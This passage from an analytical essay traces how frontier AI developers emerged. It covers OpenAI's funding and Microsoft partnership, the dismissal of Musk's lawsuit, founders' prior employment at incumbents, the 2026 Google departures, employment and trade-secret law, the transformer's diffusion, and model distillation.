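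Google also supplied computing to OpenAI, which Altman had helped to start so that someone other than Google would build AI first. OpenAI had been running at least some of its experiments on Google's machines when Altman told Musk in December 2018 that he was working on a deal "to move our computing from Google to Microsoft".

Altman had meanwhile found a way to take investors' money without giving up the non-profit. In March 2018 Zilis reported that four or five large companies were interested in investing for a capped return, apparently just to get access to OpenAI's work. A year later OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that the non-profit's board controlled. The first investors, including Hoffman and Khosla Ventures, could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would belong to the non-profit.

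In the draft announcement, OpenAI gave compute as the main reason. It expected to need many billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and had been unable to raise that much as a non-profit. Altman sent Musk the draft on 6 March 2019 and mentioned that he was already discussing an investment of several billion dollars. Microsoft became an investor that year, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

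Karpathy had correctly predicted that OpenAI would need a large company's money, but he thought it would have to come from Tesla, and it came from Microsoft. Musk's 0% estimate is harder to judge because he had made an exception for a dramatic change in resources, which Microsoft provided.

### What the court decided

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had "stolen a charity" by using his donations to build a business. He asked the court to remove both men and order more than $100 billion paid to OpenAI's non-profit arm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. OpenAI replied that he was trying to harm a competitor of his own company, xAI.

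Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already considered some of the emails in 2025, when Musk asked her to stop OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. She found them "highly suggestive" but not enough to show that he was likely to win, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. It was "a toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, and there was evidence that he had considered such a conversion himself.

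Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint (Fortune, 2026). One was breach of charitable trust, which alleged that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose, and the other was unjust enrichment. Microsoft was a defendant only because Musk accused it of helping with the breach.

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims too late. The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its findings and dismissed the claims. As 宁明亮Seerning explains, jurors were to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form if they found that the time limit had passed. They therefore never decided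 whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors or whether Microsoft had helped it do so.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He could not appeal immediately because other claims in the case were still open, and a party normally has to wait for the whole case to end. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the two claims. According to 宁明亮Seerning, by mid-August she had not issued one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. Some summer headlines about a Ninth Circuit appeal concern a different case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

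If Musk had sued a few years earlier, the jury would have had to decide whether OpenAI had kept its promises. He might still have lost, and judges are reluctant to undo a restructuring that state officials have accepted. But Altman and Brockman still lead OpenAI partly because Musk missed the deadline to sue, a reason unrelated to talent or compute.

### A new rival or another incumbent's partner?

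OpenAI's history fits two different accounts of who controls frontier AI. In one, a handful of researchers who were free to leave created a rival to Google within a few years. In the other, they found they couldn't compete alone and had to join forces with another large company.

The second account is supported by unusually good witnesses. By early 2018, Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karpathy had disagreed about who should run OpenAI, how to fund it and whether it had any chance of success, but they all agreed that it needed far more compute than it had. Because their interests conflicted, their agreement is stronger evidence than any one of their emails, even if lawyers chose the emails.

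Without Microsoft, OpenAI could probably have gone on for years as a good research laboratory with a small cluster. In December 2018 Altman expected to have enough money for about two more years, even if OpenAI grew fast, and the first investors in the new company were not large technology companies. But OpenAI needed Microsoft, or another company as rich, to train the largest models.

OpenAI gave up some independence when it partnered with Microsoft, though people disagree about how much. Musk and xAI are still suing over the partnership under competition law, alleging that Microsoft got an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to supply its compute, and that OpenAI's investors had to limit their investments in rivals. The judge has said she doubts these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but she has not dismissed them. In a separate case, ChatGPT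 users alleged that Microsoft had harmed OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A judge threw out their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. No court has found that Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

The first account explains why Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which the second does not. Microsoft already had a research laboratory, a cloud business and large profits. It had bid unsuccessfully for Sutskever's company in 2012, and in 2019 it invested in OpenAI, where he was chief scientist. If compute had been enough, Microsoft could have trained the models itself. It presumably thought that OpenAI's team would be hard to put together any other way.

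Brockman made a similar case for the team to Musk in January 2018, when he listed eight breakthroughs that people in the field admired. Before joining OpenAI, Sutskever and his colleague Diederik Kingma had helped create three of them: AlexNet, a machine-translation system and the variational autoencoder, a type of network that can generate new images. Brockman was defending his own record and chose the list himself, but it shows the kind of researchers OpenAI's salaries had attracted. It also shows how little hold an employer had on its researchers, since Sutskever had done the translation work at Google.

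OpenAI's founding therefore broke Google's hold on the leading researchers, but it weakened the hold of the incumbents as a group much less, since another incumbent's money helped end Google's lead. Google had both Sutskever and the most GPUs, yet a rival held the top score for most of 2023–2026. This counts against the claim that the hiring fixed which companies lead, but it fits the claim about people much better. OpenAI also added one to the number of frontier developers, but only after finding a backer that few other start-ups could hope to find.

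The early hiring also helped prompt OpenAI's founding, an effect that neither account includes. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they were afraid of what Google might do with the researchers it had gathered. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and in 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told him they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Buying DeepMind gave Google a strong laboratory, but it also helped motivate the founders of Google's most successful competitor. Without the purchase, these four might well have stayed in their old jobs.

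## Where did the founders of today's frontier labs come from?

Of OpenAI's four leaders at its launch, only Sutskever had worked for an incumbent. Other developers have closer ties to the 2012–2015 hiring. Dario Amodei's first job in AI was at Baidu, Mustafa Suleyman joined Google when it bought DeepMind, and all three founders of the French company Mistral had worked for Google or Facebook. If jobs like these produced today's leaders, the hiring may have determined which people lead frontier AI, even though it didn't determine which companies do.

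### The founders' earlier careers

Amodei trained as a biophysicist and was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford when Ng's new laboratory at Baidu hired him in November 2014. He worked there on speech recognition for about a year, moved to Google in October 2015 and joined OpenAI in mid-2016. He left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Two incumbents therefore hired him between 2012 and 2015, though he spent less than two years at them in total.

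His co-founders took different routes to Anthropic. According to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*, Chris Olah spent three years at Google Brain before he joined OpenAI in 2018, so he must have started at Google in about 2015. Tom Brown joined OpenAI in 2016, left for Google and returned in 2018. Jared Kaplan was a physics professor who became a consultant to OpenAI, where he did research with Dario Amodei and another physicist, Sam McCandlish. Jack Clark had been a journalist, and Daniela Amodei had worked at the payments company Stripe.

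The table below sorts 28 people who held the top executive or research posts at 11 AI developers when each began. It includes all seven Anthropic founders. Each person appears in the leftmost column that fits. Internships count as training, not as jobs.

| Developer and starting year | Joined an incumbent in 2012–2015 | Joined an incumbent later | Studied or did research under someone in the first category | No such link |
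|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Ilya Sutskever | | | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Dario Amodei, Chris Olah | Tom Brown | Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish | Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark |
| xAI, 2023 | | Igor Babuschkin | | Elon Musk |
| Mistral, 2023 | | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | | |
| Microsoft AI, 2024 | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan | | | |
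| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | | Daniel Levy | Daniel Gross |
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | | Barret Zoph | John Schulman | Mira Murati |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence, 2025 | Yann LeCun, Alexandre LeBrun | | | |
| Zhipu, 2019 | | | | Tang Jie, Zhang Peng |
| DeepSeek, 2023 | | | | Liang Wenfeng |
| Moonshot AI, 2023 | | | Yang Zhilin | |
| **People, each counted once** | **7** | **6** | **5** | **10** |

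Thirteen of the 28 had worked for an incumbent, and another five had learned from someone who joined one early. But these counts depend on whom the table includes. Of the 11 researchers and engineers who started xAI with Musk, it includes only Babuschkin, who came from DeepMind and ran much of xAI's engineering. Several of the others had also worked at Google or DeepMind, and one, Jimmy Ba, had been Hinton's student. The table also leaves out Benjamin Mann, whom Anthropic's prospectus describes as "often referred to as a co-founder", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

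The column for students and junior colleagues is the least reliable. Four of its five members are there because they did research at OpenAI when Sutskever or Amodei had a senior post there. The fifth, Yang, is there because he worked with Quoc Le at Google while he was a PhD student. If any job at OpenAI counted as a link, Murati, Clark and Daniela Amodei would move into this column too.

The three Chinese companies in the table have weaker links to the incumbents than the others do. Tang and Zhang came from Tsinghua University, and Liang ran a hedge fund before he founded DeepSeek, which recruited mostly in China.

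### Who was already successful?

The incumbents hired LeCun, Suleyman, LeBrun, Sutskever and Simonyan because of what they had already done, so those jobs can't explain their earlier success. LeCun was one of the best-known scientists in the field when Facebook hired him. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, and LeBrun had founded Wit.ai, a speech start-up that Facebook bought in January 2015. Sutskever had helped build AlexNet, and Simonyan had co-designed the network that came second to Google's in the 2014 ImageNet contest.

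Amodei and Olah were much nearer the start of their careers in AI, so they are the founders whom the hiring is most likely to have turned into leaders. A chain of events connects Amodei to the DNNresearch auction, which by Yu's account helped persuade Baidu's executives to take deep learning seriously. They hired Ng, whose laboratory hired Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. If Baidu had never bid, Amodei might have become a professor, as he had once planned.

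Each step is plausible, but the same result might have come about in other ways. Kaplan went from physics to OpenAI without working for an incumbent, and perhaps Amodei could have too. Even without Amodei, other OpenAI staff might have left to start a rival.

A classification by employer also misses indirect influence, such as the fear of Google that helped prompt Altman and Musk to start OpenAI.

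### The 2026 departures from Google

Six of Google's best-known AI researchers and engineers announced that they were leaving in the summer of 2026.

| Person | Joined Google or DeepMind | Announced departure | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer | 2000, and again in 2024 | June 2026 | OpenAI |
| John Jumper | 2017 | June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Jeff Dean | 1999 | August 2026 | Discovery Loop |
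| Sanjay Ghemawat | 1999 | August 2026 | Discovery Loop |
| Quoc Le | 2013 | August 2026 | Discovery Loop |
| Oriol Vinyals | 2013 | August 2026 | Discovery Loop |

Only Le and Vinyals had joined Google during the 2012–2015 hiring. Dean and Ghemawat had built much of the software that runs Google's data centres long before the company bought DNNresearch, and Dean co-founded Google Brain in 2011. Google's strength in AI therefore came partly from people it had employed for years, a fact that histories of the famous acquisitions tend to omit.

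Shazeer went to lead OpenAI's research on model architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. He left Google less than two years after the Character.AI deal that brought him back. Two days after Shazeer announced his move, Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, said he would join Anthropic after a break. He had last worked on AI coding tools at Google, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*.

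Neither man gave a detailed reason. The Indian Express' *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reported that Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, suggested OpenAI and Anthropic could offer researchers less bureaucracy. Former employees said Google's researchers had to deal with internal politics to get computing power, according to Hindustan Times. In 2013 Google attracted Hinton by offering him bigger models than anyone else could. A company with more compute than its rivals can lose that recruiting advantage if its researchers have to compete with one another, and with its products, for access.

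Dean's group left on 5 August to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), Dean said the team would be freer outside a public company to make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Google invested anyway and agreed to supply cloud computing.

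In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced on 2 December that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 staff, or about $28 million per person. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Alphabet, Hinton and LeCun also invested. Dean claims that his team is at least ten times as productive per person as others he has seen, but he doesn't say how he measured productivity.

Discovery Loop has little money by frontier standards. Anthropic has already committed to pay nearly 60 times as much within 12 months, mostly for compute. If Discovery Loop built a model that matched Anthropic's best, it would be strong evidence that an exceptional team can make up for a lack of money. But it has not released such a model, and it may not be trying to build one.

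### Hassabis's new job and what followed

On the day Dean left, Hassabis stopped being chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, with few direct reports, according to Reuters. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily management as a senior vice president. He reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

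Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture", according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026). Pichai said the two had long been discussing such a role. But Google's flagship Gemini model was also months late, and Alphabet didn't explain the timing of the changes. It is therefore unclear whether Hassabis chose to go or came under pressure.

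Google bought DeepMind in 2014, but Hassabis ran it for another 12 years. That gave him considerable power over what it built, although Google's management could replace him. He can still advise on models and research, but Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini's development.

In September Google launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for research on the effects of AGI (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). Hassabis leads it with fellow DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Google executive James Manyika. Each article it publishes carries a notice that its views aren't Google's policy, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind*. Hassabis can use the institute to influence public debate, but it gives him no direct say over what Google releases.

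Google meanwhile improved its models, releasing four new versions of Gemini in the following months. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that by 30 November the Financial Times judged that these versions had helped restore Google's standing. Google recovered within months of losing Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer, who had jointly led Gemini's development.

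This suggests that Google's advantage lies partly in its remaining staff, software and computers. Kavukcuoglu credited Google's research, data centres and chips, as well as AI models that help build their successors. But he was not impartial, and Hassabis had already mentioned Gemini 4 in his August memo, so at least some of the work began before that month's departures. The recovery shows that Google could finish these models without their former leaders, but not that it could have started them. The models it designs from scratch in 2027 will be a better test.

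Google's early acquisitions also still matter to it. Kavukcuoglu, who now runs its AI laboratory, was one of the roughly 50 people who joined Google when it bought DeepMind in 2014. He had been LeCun's doctoral student at New York University and joined DeepMind in 2012. Pichai credits him with starting DeepMind's deep-learning team in his memo, reproduced in The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*.

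### How many such links would we expect anyway?

The Straits Times reports that few engineers have extensive experience building large, general AI models, and that Google historically employed most of them. If so, most founders with that experience would have worked at Google even if working there made nobody more likely to found a lab. This base rate is an objection to reading much into the founders' careers.

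The objection applies most directly to the researchers, because people like Altman and Musk did not come from AI research. By a generous definition, 18 of the 28 people in the founders' table were mainly AI researchers or research engineers before they founded or led these companies, and 11 of those 18 had worked for an incumbent.

Let *s* be the share of these founders who had worked for an incumbent, here 11/18 or 61%, and let *b* be the same share among all researchers who could plausibly have founded such a company. A former employee's chance of becoming a founder, divided by anyone else's, is then

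*s*(1 − *b*) / [*b*(1 − *s*)].

If a third of the eligible researchers had worked for an incumbent, former employees were about 3.1 times as likely as others to become founders. The ratio falls to 1.6 if half had, and to 0.8 if two thirds had, which would mean former employees were slightly less likely to become founders.

Nobody has measured *b* for this group. By Bengio's narrow definition, the incumbents probably employed at least a third of deep-learning experts in mid-2014. By the early 2020s, the share who had ever worked for an incumbent may well have been higher, since people kept moving in and out. But the field had grown enormously by then, and most new researchers worked elsewhere. The ratio could easily be above or below one.

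The list has only 18 people, so small changes to it also matter a great deal. The founders aren't independent observations either. Lample and Lacroix were colleagues at Facebook before they started Mistral with Mensch, so one decision to start a company added three people to the count.

The list also omits people whose companies failed or gave up. Shazeer of Character.AI, David Luan of Adept and Suleyman of Inflection had all worked for Google, and all three left their start-ups for large companies in 2024. Suleyman is in the table only because Microsoft then put him in charge of a new AI division. Leaving out failures would exaggerate the value of an early job at an incumbent if former employees failed more often than other founders, and understate it if they failed less often. To find out, researchers would have to list every start-up that set out to build a frontier model and compare how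 those with and without founders from incumbents fared.

Some companies in the table haven't succeeded yet either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have ever set a record on Epoch's index. Four of their 11 founders had worked for an incumbent, and five had no link to one. This small group gives less support to the idea that founders needed training at an incumbent, though two of the four were Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who led the research.

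Even a reliable ratio of three wouldn't show that the jobs caused the success, because the incumbents tried to hire the most capable people. A better comparison group would be researchers who turned down similar offers from the same companies in the same years. Schulman would belong in this group because he had an offer from DeepMind but worked at OpenAI instead. Bengio also refused to leave his university for a company. If the people who declined were just as likely to found frontier developers later, the jobs probably added little. But people who turn down a safe, well-paid job may already be more inclined to start companies, which would bias the comparison.

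A fairer test would follow researchers with borderline papers and count who became founders, since a lucky acceptance made researchers in Miserocchi and colleagues' study more likely to join a large technology company. However, an accepted paper also helps a researcher raise money directly, and founders are very rare. If luck had moved an extra 5% of the study's 18,000 people into large companies, and one in a thousand of those recruits had founded a frontier developer as a result, there would be about one extra founder, too few to tell apart from chance.

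### When does a former employer keep control?

A firm doesn't control a company merely because it once employed the founders. Baidu gave Amodei his first job in AI but has no known power over Anthropic. Google's influence over Anthropic comes from its investment and compute, not from having employed Amodei for less than a year. Amazon has at least as much influence, though none of Anthropic's seven founders came from Amazon's research laboratories.

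Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how to vote its special share, as Protos points out. Dario Amodei, Olah and Brown all worked for Google, so former Google employees are one vote short of a majority. But Google can't tell them how to vote, and they have no obvious reason to vote together.

A lab's leaders can come from one company while another company controls the lab, as at Microsoft AI. In 2014, Google bought the companies where Suleyman and Simonyan worked, but since 2024 both have worked for Microsoft, which decides what they can spend and release. At xAI, Babuschkin left in 2025 and Ba in early 2026, while Musk, who had never worked for an incumbent, stayed in charge.

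Discovery Loop is harder to classify. Pichai called it independent, but Google is an investor, supplies its cloud computing and plans to work with it on machine learning software. Neither his memo nor Dean's announcement gives the size of Google's stake or its voting rights, if any. A minority stake without special rights would leave Dean free to compete with his former employer. But he would still rent computers from Google, and he would be fully independent only if he could move his experiments to another supplier at a reasonable cost.

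## How did the incumbents' know-how reach their rivals?

When Dario Amodei moved from Baidu to Google and then to OpenAI, each new employer benefited from what he had learned at the last one. Know-how also left the incumbents in published papers, free software and, later, models that anyone could download. A paper can describe a neural network exactly, but readers rarely learn from it how to judge, days into a training run, whether a rising error is a passing fluctuation or a fault. That kind of skill is called tacit knowledge, and people pick it up through experience. The incumbents could protect their lead by keeping their staff if rivals mostly needed tacit knowledge, but they gave much of that lead away if the published methods mattered more.

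### What departing staff may take with them

Tacit knowledge moves best when the people who have it change jobs, so the law on changing jobs affects how fast it spreads. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, compared California's Silicon Valley with Route 128, the cluster of technology companies outside Boston. The political scientist AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed Silicon Valley's greater success to a culture in which engineers changed employers often and took their know-how with them. Gilson thought the law had helped create that culture. Massachusetts enforced non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining or starting a competitor for some time after they leave. California did not, because its code voids any contract that restrains a person "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind", as Vanderbilt Law School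 quotes it.

California's ban on non-competes dates from the 1870s, when the state was trying to make one legal system out of Spanish, Mexican and English law. The ban later solved a problem for technology companies, each of which would like to recruit from its rivals while keeping its own staff. A company that gave up non-competes alone would lose people and gain nothing in return, but the ban applies to every company in the state. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco pointed out that Silicon Valley companies dislike losing valued employees as much as companies elsewhere do, so culture alone doesn't explain why so many people leave.

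The two regions differ in many ways besides employment law, so this comparison can't settle the matter. Michigan provides a better test because it repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that inventors there then changed employers less often than inventors in comparable states. That supports the claim that non-competes keep people from changing employers, but not the further claim that job-hopping makes a region rich. Gilson himself warned that other states might not get California's results by copying its law, since companies have less reason to do original research if their rivals can soon hire the people who did it.

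OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in or near Silicon Valley, and California law voids most employee non-competes. Google could offer Sutskever more money to stay in 2015, but it could not use a non-compete to stop him from joining OpenAI. OpenAI could not use one against Amodei's group either when they left to found Anthropic five years later.

DeepMind's London staff are less free to join rivals, because British courts enforce non-competes they consider reasonable. heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, relaying a 2025 Business Insider report, cites two former employees who said six-month clauses were common at DeepMind, including for some people who had worked on Gemini. Senior researchers had agreed to a full year. Google called its terms standard market practice. On Epoch AI's index, a model has held the lead for a median of about seven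 weeks, so the top model typically changes three or four times in six months. After that long away, a researcher's knowledge of Google's plans is out of date, though skill at training models lasts longer.

Some British staff also signed a promise never to criticise Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The promise never stopped anyone from working for a rival, and a Google executive told staff in October 2026 that the company would not enforce it against people who leave.

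### xAI's case against OpenAI

Even in California, employees may not take trade secrets with them, but a recent case shows how hard it is to hold their new employer responsible. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information to OpenAI (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight people who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI itself (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)*, 2026).

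xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about one engineer, Xuechen Li, who had worked on training xAI's Grok 4 model. While OpenAI was recruiting him, it asked him to give a presentation on a past project, as it usually asks candidates to do. xAI alleged that his slides covered its training recipes, the methods that had given the best results and the problems it had run into, and that the first slide bore the words "confidential material". It argued that OpenAI's engineers must have realised what they were hearing.

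Lin dismissed this version too, on 15 June 2026, and did not allow xAI to amend it again. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, and they would risk a lawsuit each time if such questions were enough to support a claim. The word "confidential" might have referred to Li's own non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI. xAI also alleged only that OpenAI received trade secrets, which would not be enough even if OpenAI had known what it was hearing. The federal law covers acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, and courts have read "acquiring" to mean taking active steps to get it.

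Lin was deciding only whether xAI's allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim, not whether Li had revealed anything. In a separate lawsuit, Li refused to say whether he had, citing his right not to incriminate himself. The court also did not have to consider how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used its secrets. In its blog post *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden expects this to be one of the hardest questions in such cases. A finished model gives little sign of which training tricks its developers used.

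Trade-secret law protects files much better than know-how. An engineer who copies source code can expect to be sued, but a company takes little legal risk by hiring an engineer for good judgement about training runs.

### The transformer's route out of Google

In June 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once. For each word it calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one word by the keys of the others to score how relevant each of them is, then averages their values using those scores as weights. For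 a whole sentence the calculation is

softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*,

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of all the queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These are multiplications of large tables, which GPUs do well.

Rivals needed little equipment to try the transformer. Google's larger version took three and a half days to train on eight GPUs, and the team released the code. A year later OpenAI published its first GPT model, a transformer it had trained for about a month on eight GPUs. None of the transformer paper's eight authors had worked at OpenAI by then, so the paper and the code were enough for OpenAI to build on. Sutskever, one of GPT's four authors, had built the kind of translation systems at Google that the transformer replaced, which probably helped him see its value quickly.

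All eight authors eventually left Google.

| Author | Left Google | Next company |
|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | 2017 | NEAR, an AI start-up that turned to blockchain |
| Aidan Gomez | An intern in 2017 | Cohere, language models for businesses |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | OpenAI |
| Noam Shazeer | 2021 | Character.AI, chatbots |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Inceptive, RNA medicines |
| Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar | 2021 | Adept, software that operates other software |
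| Llion Jones | 2023 | Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo |

Seven of the transformer's eight inventors helped found companies. None of those companies has set a record on Epoch's index, although some never tried to build a frontier model. The transformer helped OpenAI, which at first had only the paper, far more than it helped most of its inventors. This counts against the simplest form of the people claim, because the inventors left Google and their new companies did not take the lead. Google had the inventors, the code and more GPUs than anyone, but it was slow to release generative AI products. According to Hindustan Times, Shazeer left for that reason.

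In December 2025, Hinton asked Dean whether Google regretted publishing the transformer paper, and Dean said no. He was speaking for his employer in front of an audience, so he was unlikely to say anything else, but there is a good case for his answer. The idea of attention came from a 2014 paper by Bengio's group in Montreal, which Google's researchers could read because universities publish their work. Another laboratory might well have found the transformer within a few years if Google had kept it secret.

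### The end of open publication

By the time Dean gave that answer, Google had become much less willing to publish. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Dean told his researchers to share papers only after the work had gone into products. Google's 2022 report on its PaLM model gave the model's size, 540 billion parameters, but its report on PaLM 2 a year later did not. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and quoted a researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

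OpenAI began withholding technical details at about the same time. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, number of layers and training data mix. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gave none of these, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years. In 2016 he had defended openness as a way to recruit, but by 2023 OpenAI had no trouble recruiting and had a product to protect.

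Secrecy seems to delay rivals by a few months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, without explaining the training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model, called R1. Karpathy had written in 2018 that companies can quickly copy a published algorithm, and DeepSeek needed only about four months even without a published method to copy. But o1's release had already shown that the approach worked, so DeepSeek knew it was worth trying.

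As companies publish less of their research, employees who change jobs take more unpublished knowledge with them. Google brought Shazeer back in 2024 to improve its reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. When he joined OpenAI in 2026, he had spent almost two years on Gemini research that Google had mostly not published. He is not allowed to take documents or disclose Google's secrets, but he can't easily forget which approaches failed.

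### Why companies gave their software away

When Krizhevsky built AlexNet in 2012, he had to write his own code to run the calculations on GPUs. Google removed much of that work in November 2015 by releasing TensorFlow, a free software framework for building neural networks. A programmer describes the layers of a network, and TensorFlow handles the backpropagation and sends the calculations to the GPU. Facebook released PyTorch in 2017. It runs each operation immediately, as ordinary Python does, which makes mistakes easier to find. With either framework, a competent student could write a network like AlexNet in a few dozen lines.

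In Google's announcement of TensorFlow, Jeff Dean and Rajat Monga wrote that they hoped to create an open standard for exchanging research ideas. Google also stood to gain because outsiders would find and fix faults, new recruits would already know its tools, and people who built models in TensorFlow might rent Google's computers to run them. Facebook had no cloud business, but it got the free improvements and the trained recruits. Rivals could already get similar software elsewhere, since Bengio's laboratory in Montreal had released a framework called Theano years earlier and Berkeley had one called Caffe.

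OpenAI used both free frameworks, writing the code for its first GPT in TensorFlow and adopting PyTorch as its standard in January 2020. So Google's most successful rival built its first GPT with Google's architecture and software while still renting some of its computing from Google.

The first public version of TensorFlow ran on only one machine. Google released a version for many machines five months later, but training a very large model also requires dividing it among hundreds or thousands of GPUs without leaving most of them idle. Nvidia and Microsoft published software for this in 2019 and 2020. They had a similar motive to Google's, because Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft rents them out. Framework code has stayed open while research papers have become scarcer, probably because a company that sells computing benefits when more people know how to use it.

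### Downloading and imitating models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of a training run without paying for it. They can run the model, adapt it to new tasks with a little more training, and keep it even if the developer later withdraws it. The weights don't include the training data, the training code or the record of failed experiments, so a user who wants a better model must usually wait for the developer's next release. Downloading a model gives users no control over what the frontier developers build next.

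Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind on average. Its 2026 estimates of the lag are somewhat longer, from a little over four months on its index to as many as seven in cybersecurity. These estimates rely on benchmarks, and developers who train with well-known tests in mind can make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. But even a lag of seven months is short compared with the years it takes to build a research group.

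Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is a cheaper way to catch up than starting from nothing. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), while all three were at Google. In their example, a network that recognises a photograph of a BMW also gives a small probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot". These probabilities indicate which things resemble each other, and a smaller network learns faster from them than from the label "BMW" alone.

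Rivals can seldom get the full list of probabilities from a commercial model, so they train their own models on its written answers. In 2023, researchers at Stanford used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to turn a small Meta model into a passable assistant, called Alpaca, for less than $600. Gudibande and colleagues (2023) tested such models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. People at first rated the imitations about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had copied its confident style but gained little ability on tasks the examples did not cover.

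Distillation works better when the answers include the reasoning. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on examples produced with R1, and the model scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, the model scored 47.0%.

The leading developers have tried to stop rivals from distilling their models. Their terms of service forbid it, and OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its rivals as copyists, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the rivals' models. If the accusation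 is correct, the restrictions made copying harder but didn't prevent it. Distillation also requires someone else to have built a stronger model first, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

### Skill, scale and the value of a published idea

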